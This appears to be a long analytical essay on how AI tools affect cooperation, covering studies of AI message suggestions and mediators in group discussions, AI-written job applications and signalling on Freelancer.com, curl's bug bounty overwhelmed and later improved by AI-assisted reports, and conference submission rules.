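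Workers who use AI can also lose the trust of others, even if they treat their colleagues as before. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors were told whether an employee had used AI, then decided whether to trust the employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. Some of this caution is reasonable, because AI makes mistakes that a busy employee may not catch. But if supervisors respond by checking every report, the team loses the time that trust used to save, and employees have a reason to hide their use of AI.

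## Suggested messages between people who disagree

A chatbot that advises one side in a quarrel affects the other side only indirectly, but a writing assistant suggests words that the other side will read. Many messaging programs now offer such suggestions, often adapted to the user's own opinions and style. Adapted suggestions may suit each user and still make it harder for people who disagree to keep talking to each other. People who stop talking have fewer chances to return a favour or settle on a compromise.

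*From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) tested how suggestions affect whom people choose to talk to. The latest version reports 711 participants, with 557 in the main experiment and 154 in a condition the researchers added later. Earlier versions reported only the main experiment.

### Four rounds of argument

Each session had 6 to 15 people, in groups of two to four. Everyone in a session discussed the same controversial topic, such as immigration or military spending. The researchers picked the topic that session's participants disagreed on most, using a survey in which people rated their agreement with a statement from −3 to +3. After three minutes of chat, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. They did this four times.

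In 20 of the sessions, people wrote everything themselves. In another 20 (individual assistance), OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a new message whenever someone in the group posted, using only the participant's own opinion and the chat so far. In the last 20 (relational assistance), the model also received the other group members' opinions. Participants could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

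Suppose a participant opposes stricter immigration rules that most of the group favours. One individual suggestion for this situation included the line "fear-driven narratives only distract from implementing real, practical solutions". With a relational suggestion, the participant would first acknowledge that children's safety is important and then add that "supporting migrants can enrich our community in meaningful ways too".

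The assistant in the individual condition was probably harsher than many commercial assistants. The researchers instructed the model to reinforce the participant's view "even if it is divisive" and to be firm rather than look for compromise. They consider this similar to common forms of personalisation, but an assistant that only shortens a message or corrects its grammar might have weaker effects.

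### How the groups changed

The main measure, stance assortativity, is the correlation between the opinions of people who share a group. If two people at +3 and two at −3 split into pairs, the correlation is 1 when the members of each pair agree and −1 when they disagree. The table shows the average change per round, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Change per round | No assistance | Individual | Relational |
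|---|---|---|---|
| Stance assortativity | +0.017 | +0.007 | −0.039 |
| Difference of opinion between groups (points) | +0.11 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
| Difference of opinion within groups (points) | −0.03 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Conversation partners per person | +0.36 | +0.54 | +0.33 |

Relational suggestions made the groups more mixed. By the end of a session, assortativity had fallen by 0.135 on average, and the trend differed significantly from the one without assistance (P = 0.004). Opinions within groups also became more varied, though that result is less certain (P = 0.070).

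Individual suggestions had no measurable effect on overall sorting (P = 0.608), but the distance between groups grew nearly three times as fast with them as when people wrote without help (P = 0.004). The abstract of an earlier version of the paper overstated these findings by saying that individual suggestions led users to segregate into like-minded groups.

Both results can be true at once. People with individual assistance tended to gather in one large group while a few drifted away from it. If those few held unusually strong views, the groups' views would end up far apart even though most participants still talked to people who disagreed with them.

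### From a suggested sentence to a mixed group

GPT-4o wrote 45.1% of the messages in the individual condition and 37.0% in the relational one, and participants sent nearly all of these unedited. Participants with individual suggestions sent up to 37.9% more messages than those without assistance, and those with relational suggestions sent up to 20.0% more. The people who relied most on the AI also posted most, so a minority of heavy users could set the tone of the discussion for everyone.

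The suggestions also changed the tone of the messages. Software scored each message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average was 0.113 without assistance and 0.249 with relational suggestions, while individual suggestions raised it only slightly. With relational assistance, even the messages people wrote themselves were warmer than messages in the sessions without AI.

Warmer messages did not keep people from leaving their groups. About a third of participants changed groups after each round in all three conditions. The suggestions seem to have affected which groups people left and joined. Participants also rarely changed each other's minds, since only 6.4% changed their stated opinion at any point.

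Huq and colleagues think the groups became more mixed because friendly, active conversations keep people with different views together. Without assistance, people's messages became colder as others in their group disagreed with them more, but with relational suggestions the tone hardly changed.

This part of the explanation is less certain than the overall result. In the paper's estimates, a warmer tone predicted a more mixed group in the next round only when the group exchanged more than about 30 messages. A typical group without assistance exchanged about 17, and at that level a warmer tone predicted a less mixed group. A separate analysis of whole sessions fits the researchers' explanation better. But they randomly assigned only the suggestions, not the tone or number of messages, so the experiment shows that relational suggestions led to more mixed groups, but not how.

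The added condition tested whether people need an AI for this. Its 154 participants got no suggestions, only a reminder that stayed on the screen to acknowledge others' points, look for common ground and be cooperative. Their messages became slightly more positive, but their groups sorted by opinion just as much as those without a reminder. People who know how to be conciliatory may still struggle to find the words in three minutes. However, these sessions took place separately from the main experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to get a reminder or suggestions.

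### A cooperation game after the chat

Nobody in this experiment had to give anything up for anyone else, and a person who left a group took nothing from it, so joining a mixed group is not yet cooperation. A companion experiment, *Relational AI* (Claggett, Kraut and Shirado, 2025), did measure cooperation. Its 482 participants first answered a survey about their opinions. The researchers then paired each participant with someone who did or did not share their views. The partners chatted and then played a prisoner's dilemma.

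Some participants chatted without AI. Others received personalised suggestions, which GPT-4 adapted to their views and way of writing. A third group received relational suggestions, whose style depended on whether the partners agreed.

People normally cooperate more readily with those who share their views. Personalised suggestions widened this gap, while relational suggestions closed it by increasing cooperation between people who disagreed.

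A wider gap could mean that people treated their allies better rather than their opponents worse. Players can defect out of greed as well as distrust, so the result is better evidence about cooperation than about trust, although the researchers describe the game as a behavioural test of trust.

The size of the effect also depends on how one counts. In slides about the experiment, Shirado presents the share of pairs in which both partners cooperated, which magnifies differences in individual cooperation rates. If partners act independently, a drop in individual cooperation from 80% to 70% lowers the share of pairs in which both cooperate from 64% to 49%. But counting pairs does rule out the worrying explanation that friendly messages lured one partner into cooperating while the other defected, because that would have lowered the share, and it rose.

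In Shirado's view, personalised suggestions, like autosteering, help one party without considering the relationship. Shirado says relational assistance changes how people say something but not what they say. But a relational suggestion can also change what they say. In the immigration example, the participant who sends the relational suggestion concedes a point about children's safety that they may not believe. If an agreement later depends on that concession, the other side could feel deceived.

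### AI as a mediator

Other researchers have used AI openly to bring people with different views together. In a 2023 experiment by Brigham Young University (BYU) and Duke University, people with opposing views on gun control chatted in pairs. An AI tool occasionally offered one person in each pair a more polite version of their message with the same content. According to BYU, the suggestions improved the conversations.

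The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these rankings to choose which drafts the group sees. The members vote on them and criticise the winner, and the system produces a revised version. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

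Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred them, a modest lead. Groups were less divided after the process, and the researchers found similar results with a representative sample of the British population. The first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the group, and the revised ones gave them somewhat more weight.

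These results are good evidence that AI can help people find wording they all accept, but weaker evidence about cooperation, because nobody had to act on the statement. For example, a residents' association might agree that everyone should contribute fairly to a new roof and still fail to collect the money.

The voting rule also determines whose agreement counts. Tessler and colleagues discuss rules that weigh everyone equally and one that considers only the most dissatisfied member, and they note that designers could amplify minority views further. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who objects to building systems to maximise consensus because this may conflict with real deliberation, in which people are free to go on disagreeing.

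*Habermolt* (2026) points out that scale is another limit, because even if a mediator can process thousands of opinions, thousands of people still have to write them, read the result and respond.

Mediation can also help groups whose members want the same thing but fail to pool what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had information that the others lacked, and on its own it pointed to a different candidate, so the groups could find the right answer only by sharing. They earned a bonus if all three members chose correctly, so nobody gained by withholding information.

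In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion without knowing the right answer. It summarised what people had said, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. These groups chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without AI. Accuracy did not depend on whether one assistant addressed the whole group or each member had a private one.

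Friendlier wording does not always help, though. In *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT* (Dempsey, 2026), players could write to each other before economic games. When a language model edited the messages for tone and clarity, payoffs in the trust games fell, possibly because clumsy or cold wording helps people recognise a partner who does not mean to cooperate, and editing removes that clue.

### Who would pay for relational assistance

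Someone who buys a writing assistant mostly wants help with their own aims, so relational suggestions may be less popular than individual ones. The main experiment by Huq and colleagues gives some evidence for this. A quarter of participants offered relational suggestions never used one, compared with 18% of those offered individual suggestions. People may like suggestions that reinforce their opinions, as they like flattering advice, but the relational suggestions may also have sounded less natural.

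A softer message can be a small public good, because it improves the conversation for everyone in the group but makes the writer's own case less forceful. If the writer's share of the benefit does not make up for the lost force, a company that serves each user separately has no reason to suggest the softer version.

Often, however, the writer needs something from the reader. A tenant who wants a repair or an employee who wants to swap shifts benefits when the other person receives the message well. If that benefit outweighs the message's loss of force, even a selfish user wants the relational version, and a company can sell it without appealing to public spirit. This argument is weakest for political disputes with an audience, where a blunt message may win applause from the writer's own side.

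Employers have a stronger reason to buy assistants that help the group, since they pay for what the whole team achieves. Córdova and colleagues mention that organisations are starting to add shared assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, to their workspaces. Participants in their experiment found the shared assistant more usable than the private ones. But the private ones improved decisions just as much, so a company could also make a product for individuals that helps the group.

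Online platforms that earn money from activity may prefer individual suggestions to relational ones, even though individual suggestions moved groups further apart in the experiment by Huq and colleagues. Groups without assistance wrote less from round to round. Individual suggestions reversed this decline, and relational ones did not.

Relational assistance also needs information about people other than the user. In the experiments, participants had stated their opinions in a survey. A commercial assistant would have to infer opinions from the messages of people who may never have agreed to this, and some would object to software guessing their politics to help someone else approach them more skilfully. It is also not always good to keep people talking. For example, suggesting common ground would not help someone who leaves a group because another member harasses them.

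## Job applications written with AI

People also use AI to write job applications to employers they don't know. Both sides gain if an able person gets the job and does it well, but hiring a stranger is risky because applicants know far more about their own ability than the employer does. The employer therefore has to rely on signals such as a degree, a portfolio or a careful application.

### When a letter is informative

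The economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the main example. A signal separates able applicants from less able ones when

cost to an able applicant < reward < cost to a less able applicant.

Suppose an able worker is worth 10 more to an employer than a less able one, and the employer pays 10 more to anyone who sends a detailed letter about the job. An able applicant quickly sees what the job involves, so writing the letter takes them time and effort worth 4. It takes a less able applicant time and effort worth 12. The able applicant gains 6 by writing the letter and the less able one would lose 2, so only able applicants write one, and the employer can rely on it as a sign of ability.

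If AI lowers the effort of writing a letter to 1 for both applicants, each gains 9 by sending one. Both then send letters, and the employer learns nothing from them. The same thing can happen to bug reports, which then waste reviewers' time, and to recordings offered as evidence. But easier writing does not always destroy the signal. If the effort fell to 2 for one applicant and 11 for the other, only the first would gain by sending a letter, so the employer could still tell them apart.

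The employer will stop paying 10 for a letter that everyone sends. If half of the applicants are able, the letter is worth 5. Able applicants now end up with 4 instead of 6, and less able ones with 4 instead of nothing. This is not a social dilemma, because the less able applicants are better off. The combined total for one able and one less able applicant rises from 6 to 8, because they spend less effort on letters. The example leaves out the main danger, that the wrong person gets the job.

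### What employers paid for tailored proposals

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Applicants send a written proposal and a bid, the price they want for the job. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. More than 99.9% of the applications came from workers who had never worked for the employer before.

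The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job post, understood its goal and offered a plan, and the other four were about relevant skills, experience, English and tone. The tailoring questions counted double, but a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

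Galdin and Silbert then used actual hiring decisions to estimate how much employers valued a better proposal. They expressed this value as the cut in an applicant's bid that would have raised the chance of being hired by the same amount. The table shows the value of a proposal that was better by one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average.

| What the employer saw | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
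|---|---|---|
| A higher proposal score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| A better reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Although workers spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal on average, those who spent longer usually wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Proposals written with the tool later scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Across the site, high scores no longer predicted five-star work. The time workers spent on a proposal still predicted five-star work, but employers cannot see how long a worker spent.

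Proposal scores varied more than before, whereas in the simple example all proposals become alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference meant less.

A rise in applications may also explain part of the fall. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an employer with twice as many to read may read each less carefully. That would lower the value of tailoring even if tailoring were as informative as before. But it would not explain why high scores stopped predicting good work, so the loss of information probably explains much of the fall.

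### A simulated market without proposals

The hiring data do not show whether employers ended up with less able workers, because nobody can observe ability directly. To estimate this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. In the model, workers differ in ability and in their cost of doing the job, and each chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. Abler workers find this effort easier, much as in Spence's condition. Employers see the proposal but not the effort behind it.

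The researchers first estimated how a worker's chance of getting a job depended on bid and effort. They then assumed that workers had made the best choice for themselves, and calculated what ability and cost would explain each choice. For example, someone who spent ten minutes on a proposal probably found the effort easy, and so counts as able. Finally, the researchers used employers' decisions to estimate how much employers would pay for ability.

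They then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Workers could compete only on price, and employers knew only each worker's reputation, region and time of application.

| Group of workers | Simulated change in how often employers hire them |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| Never hired on the site before | −6.7% |
| High reputation | +2.2% |
| From English-speaking countries | +4.5% |
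| From South Asia | −2.5% |

Able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better offers elsewhere. When employers cannot recognise ability, they give more weight to price, and these workers cannot afford to bid as low as others. Workers with both very high ability and very high costs lose the most, with a fall of 24%.

In the simulation, total welfare, meaning the combined gains of workers and employers, falls by only 1%, even though there is a large change in who gets the work. Workers lose 4%, mainly because wages fall by 5%, although they no longer spend effort on proposals. Employers gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for less able workers.

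The simulation's results are not forecasts. The simulation removes all the information in proposals, whereas in the hiring data a higher score kept more than half of its value to employers. It does not let employers switch to tests or interviews, and it ignores any help that AI gives with the job itself. It infers ability from effort, so a mediocre worker with a lot of free time could count as able. This is less of a worry because the inferred ability did predict five-star work among people who got jobs.

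### The effect of one writing tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same one-click tool. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. The researchers measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job post.

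Before the tool launched, employers were more likely to contact applicants who sent tailored letters. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters were probably written with ChatGPT, but applicants who still wrote their own seem to have benefited less from the effort because others no longer wrote theirs themselves.

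Despite this, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicts a 1.5% fall in hiring. A fall that small would be hard to notice, workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, and the data end five months after its launch. Employers could also use other information, such as a worker's reputation, whose link to callbacks became 22% stronger.

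A less able person can also complete a job, so the stable figures do not show that employers were choosing equally good workers. Both studies use data from the same website, so they are not independent evidence that the same thing is happening elsewhere.

### Telling recruiters who used AI

Letters may matter more for a first full-time job, where applicants have few past results to show. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two experiments on such applications, one with students from Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands and one with recruiters online.

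In the experiment with applicants, 137 students had about an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing that ChatGPT had been used. Letters written with ChatGPT scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, a borderline significant difference, and the weakest letters improved most.

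The students with ChatGPT were not clearly more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT mostly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared more about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The students used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model might well write a convincing paragraph about motivation.

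In the other experiment, 401 recruiters graded five letters each. One group knew nothing about AI use, another knew that some applicants had used ChatGPT, and a third knew which ones had. Recruiters who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who knew which applicants had used ChatGPT graded weak and average letters much the same as recruiters who didn't. But recruiters who knew that a strong letter was written without AI graded it higher, and were keener to interview its writer, than recruiters who knew only that some applicants had used AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues interpret this as recruiters rewarding applicants for writing without help. The difference could also arise because recruiters who knew only that some applicants had used AI suspected strong letters and marked them down. Recruiters who knew a strong letter was human-written did not grade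 it clearly higher than those who had heard nothing about AI. The result rests on very few letters, because the experiment included only two strong ones written without ChatGPT and two written with it.

If the suspicion explanation is right, honest applicants suffer from AI even when they don't use it. They could say they wrote the letter themselves, but applicants who used AI could say the same, and recruiters cannot check.

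In the researchers' model, the loss from poor matches between workers and firms peaks at 0.8% of total output when about 80% of applicants use AI, and disappears when everyone does. Suppose AI turns a letter that deserves a 4 into a 6 and leaves an 8 unchanged. If only some applicants use AI, employers can't tell whether an applicant wrote a 6 unaided or used AI to improve a 4, but if everyone uses it, employers know that every 6 would have been a 4 and can correct for that.

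Employers can work out how applicants would have ranked without AI only if AI keeps their letters in the same order. On Freelancer.com it apparently did not, since proposals written with the AI tool scored lower when workers spent more time on them. When everyone there uses AI, employers may be unable to recover the original ranking.

### Applicants who write badly

Some able people write bad applications, for example because they are writing in a foreign language. AI can help them show what they can do. Cui and colleagues found that workers who had written the least tailored letters improved most with the AI tool. They also cite an earlier experiment in which software that corrected jobseekers' writing helped them find work without making employers less satisfied. Such software clarifies an applicant's own message, but a language model can also supply the message.

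On Freelancer.com, however, tailoring an application to the job mattered more than writing well. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, an increase of one standard deviation in the score for skills, experience, English and tone was worth about $7 to an applicant, compared with $27 for tailoring. A programmer with clumsy English could already stand out by tailoring the application.

Such workers may even lose from the change. When employers know less about individuals, they rely more on their beliefs about groups. Employers on the site favoured workers from some regions over others with similar bids and ratings, and they favoured South Asian workers least. This is probably why South Asian workers lose work in the simulation without proposals, while workers from English-speaking countries gain it.

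### Tests, trials and referrals

Employers can replace the cover letter with something that AI does not make easier. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. These are costly signals in Spence's sense, as long as the applicant cannot use AI during the test.

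Talking to 63 applicants for 15 minutes each would take an employer nearly 16 hours, which is too long for a job that pays about $108. Large companies have the same problem. Some have to choose among 250 or more candidates, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. Most employers therefore need a quick way to decide whom to test, and applications used to provide one.

BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 applicants. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than the recruiters' interviews, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. If these results hold elsewhere, employers could interview everyone instead of relying on letters. Applicants would then have a reason to let AI suggest answers during the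 interview, which is possible, though harder than using it to write a letter.

A referral is harder to fake than a written application, because someone who recommends a bad worker loses credibility with the employer. But applicants need to know someone who can recommend them. A graduate whose relatives work in the industry may know several such people, while an equally able immigrant knows none.

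### How newcomers get shut out

Past ratings are the easiest substitute for written applications on a site like Freelancer.com, and employers there have turned to them. This makes it hard for newcomers to get hired, because they can't earn a rating until they've had a job.

Suppose an established worker is worth 100 to an employer. A newcomer who asks for the same pay is worth 140 if able and 40 if not, and half of newcomers are able. The average newcomer is therefore worth 90, so the employer hires the established worker. Before AI, a well-tailored letter might have indicated a 70% chance that the newcomer who wrote it was able. That newcomer would have been worth 110 on average and would have gotten the job. Once AI makes such letters uninformative, the expected value of a newcomer who sends one falls back to 90, and even able newcomers lose the job to the established worker.

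Other employers lose too. Giving an unknown worker a chance costs the first employer 10 on average, but half the time it reveals someone worth 140, whom later employers can find through the ratings. This information is a public good. One employer pays for it and all of them can use it, so employers who think only about their own job will produce too little of it. Informative letters used to make up for some of this.

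Newcomers can still offer to work for less. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more than a quarter of workers behaved as if they would pay to get a job, probably because a good rating leads to more work later. This favours people who can afford to earn little at first.

There is limited evidence that newcomers have lost out. The 6.7% fall comes from the simulation. In the real data, workers with no previous jobs on the site sent 8% of the applications that employers seem to have considered before ChatGPT. Afterwards they sent 15%, largely because many more of them applied. Being considered is only the first step towards a job, however. Cui and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for first-time jobseekers elsewhere and in university admissions, where there may be no ratings to replace the letter.

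A platform that takes a share of every payment has a reason to help newcomers, because it earns money from their later jobs whoever the employer is. It could pay for short trial jobs or refund employers when a newcomer does badly. A company hiring for itself has less reason to do this, since a worker who proves able can leave for a competitor.

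## Unpaid public work: curl's bug bounty and Stack Overflow

Many public goods on the internet depend on volunteers rather than paid staff, and AI can weaken them in two ways. It can flood the volunteers with contributions that take longer to check than to produce, as happened to curl, a program that transfers data between computers. It can also answer people's questions in private, so that they stop contributing. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, lost most of its contributors.

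### Paying strangers to find flaws

curl is open-source software, which means that anyone may read, use and change its code for free. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, in roughly thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full-time, but some of the people who help to keep it secure may have only three hours a week for it.

An attacker who finds a flaw in curl could use it against many of those devices, so in April 2019 the project began offering a bounty to anyone who reported a real flaw. The program uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid more than $100,000 in rewards before it ended on 31 January 2026.

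For years, more than 15% of reports to curl's bug bounty described genuine vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop (text from a language model that nobody had properly checked). Other reports were just as bad, but he could not tell whether an AI had written them. His slides from February 2026, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, put the share of slop at 30% to 70% and describe one report in which the faulty function, the crash and the evidence for it were all invented.

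The size of the rewards helps explain the flood of reports. Rewards averaged about $1,150, so a 1% chance of getting one was worth $11.50. Few people would spend a day on a report for that, but two minutes with a chatbot might seem worthwhile. Money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because HackerOne, the platform that received the reports, found no such rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails.

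Many of the reporters also seem to have believed they were helping. People who send a false report in good faith are not knowingly exploiting the volunteers, but the volunteers lose as much time as they would to a dishonest report.

### When it pays to keep reading

Let p be the share of reports that are valid, V the value of a valid report and c the cost of reading one. Staying open to reports pays only if

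pV > c.

If a valid report is worth V = 100 and the effort of reading any report is c = 10, reading reports is worthwhile on average only when more than 10% are valid. At 15%, the average net gain is 5 per report. At 5%, the average net loss is 5 per report, so more reports increase the total loss.

According to Stenberg, three or four people dealt with each report and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, so one report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. With 5% of reports valid, the team had to read an average of 20 to find one real flaw. That took 30 to 240 hours, compared with 10 to 80 hours when 15% were valid.

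The formula does not distinguish between the people who do the work and those who benefit from it. Everyone who uses curl benefits, but a security team of seven people read the reports in 2025. Reading a report can therefore be worthwhile for the world but not for the person who reads it. Stenberg says that the team could ignore the reports but feels responsible for software it has helped to put into so many devices. This sense of responsibility helps maintain curl as a public good, but it also makes the volunteers easy to overload.

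### Declarations, bans and ridicule

In May 2025, Stenberg began asking people submitting reports whether they had used AI and promised to ban anyone who sent slop, according to a statement reproduced by Willison. He had not yet seen a valid report made with AI. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, asking worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming deterred some people, but not enough.

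Bans failed because reciprocity depends on knowing who did what, and a reporter who can return under another name loses nothing by being banned. HackerOne also lowered the reputation scores of people who sent bad reports, but that mattered only to users who had a reputation to protect.

Some people suggested charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was sound. With a $20 fee, someone with a 1% chance of an average reward would expect to gain $11.50 and lose $19.80, so would not bother. Someone with a 50% chance would expect to gain $575 and lose $10. Like a carefully written job application before AI, the fee would mainly deter people with little to offer.

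Stenberg rejected the idea of a fee because international payments and refunds would create work, and because it would also keep away some people with genuine findings. The project abolished the reward instead, which gave skilled researchers who had lived partly on bounties less reason to look at curl.

### Better reports, and more of them

Far fewer reports arrived in February 2026. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the software platform GitHub, so Stenberg could not tell how much of the drop came from ending the rewards. GitHub was unsuitable, partly because the team could not make false reports public there or label them as slop. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

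The reports improved after this. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every reporter used AI, most of the reports were very good, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Many others pointed out ordinary bugs. In an informal poll, people from many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. The end of curl's bounty cannot explain a change at Firefox, so better AI tools were probably the main cause.

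| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than one a day by late May | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | seven | one in seven |

By the simple formula, staying open was worthwhile again, but the team was in more trouble than before. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. If each took as long to read as in 2025, seven a week would take between 10 and 84 hours. He spent almost all his working days on them, and his wife expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

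Valid reports also take more work than false ones. Someone has to write a fix, find out which versions of curl have the flaw and publish a detailed warning. If r is this extra work, staying open is worthwhile only when p(V − r) > c, or p > c/(V − r). With V = 100, c = 10 and r = 30, more than 14.3% of reports have to be valid, instead of 10%.

The value of a valid report may have fallen too. By October, Stenberg was complaining that AI tools found many flaws by combining curl's settings in ways that nobody was likely to use. Such flaws are real, but fixing them protects hardly anyone. If the average value of a valid report falls from 100 to 80, more than 20% of reports must be valid for a project to gain from reading them all, so a project where only 15% are valid no longer gains.

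At least one of the findings was serious. In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The attack would be very hard to carry out, but the curl team considered the flaw one of the project's worst in a long time. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg.

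Good tools still produce many false alarms. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the curl team agreed with only one. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent 45 claimed flaws, and the team confirmed five (11%), Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. By 17 November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

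AI did not stop people from helping curl. In 2025 it mostly produced false reports, but in 2026 it helped unpaid reporters find more real flaws than ever, which has probably made curl's users safer. In both years, though, AI made the reporters' work much easier but not the volunteers'.

### A month without reports

The team announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from paying support customers. It used the time to rest, review proposed features and improve the documentation. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while.

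No new company bought a support contract to keep its access during the break. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. Each company may instead have hoped that somebody else would pay, as people often do with a public good. Stenberg had appealed for such funding in May, while predicting that little would change. Companies used curl without paying for it long before chatbots existed, but the lack of payment matters more now that there are many more reports to read.

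The team did not get the avalanche of reports it expected when it reopened. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity. A week later the rate was still low, although *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026* mentions a new piece of slop and another ban. Apparently, some people who would have sent reports in July never sent them.

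Closing the reporting channel can be dangerous, because attackers can keep searching the code with the same AI tools during the break. If Tong had found the serious flaw at the beginning of July, the normal channel would have been closed for another month. Stenberg knew of no harm from the break when it ended, but attackers don't usually disclose the flaws they find.

The relief was also short, and by October the maintainers were again close to the limit of what they could manage. On 26 October the project changed its policy so that people now report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Private reports had given the team time to prepare a fix before attackers learned of the problem. The new policy covers most reports, since over 90% of those in recent years had turned out to be below high severity.

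Reporting a flaw in public lets more people share the work it creates, though the amount of work stays the same. Anyone can now comment on whether a report is right, how serious the flaw is and whether the proposed fix works. Attackers can read the same discussion, which gives them slightly longer to exploit the flaw, but Stenberg regards this as unavoidable. The policy depends on outsiders offering to help, and there are at least some candidates, since 85 people contributed to the early September release and 55 of them were new.

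AI could also do some of the reading. If it cut the effort of handling a report from 10 units to 2, staying open would be worthwhile with only 2% of reports valid, provided the AI missed no real flaws. If it rejected half of the valid reports, the valid share would have to be above 4%. Stenberg's slides list, among AI's drawbacks, tools that dismiss valid reports, so curl would still need people to check what the software rejects.

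### Five papers and a video

Researchers who review each other's papers have a similar problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The conference's experimental rules limit each person to five submissions and require every paper to come with a video of one author explaining the work. The conference also publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

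In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years. If each paper gets three reviews, reviewers have to write about 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400. The limit of five papers per person cannot prevent this, since 333 people submitting five each could fill the list. But without the rules there might have been more submissions.

The video works like the refundable fee that curl never introduced. Someone who understands a proof can explain it in a few minutes, but anyone else has to learn it first, or at least memorise a convincing script. Publishing names addresses the weakness of curl's bans, because a researcher who wants a career in the field cannot start again under a new name every year. Both rules would be hard for curl to copy because many of its reporters use pseudonyms and have never contacted the project before.

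A long list of submissions does not show that the papers are bad. Some authors may have used AI to prove good theorems, just as some people used it to find real flaws in curl. The rules are meant to make sure that someone understands the result, and the list does not show whether the rules achieve this.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

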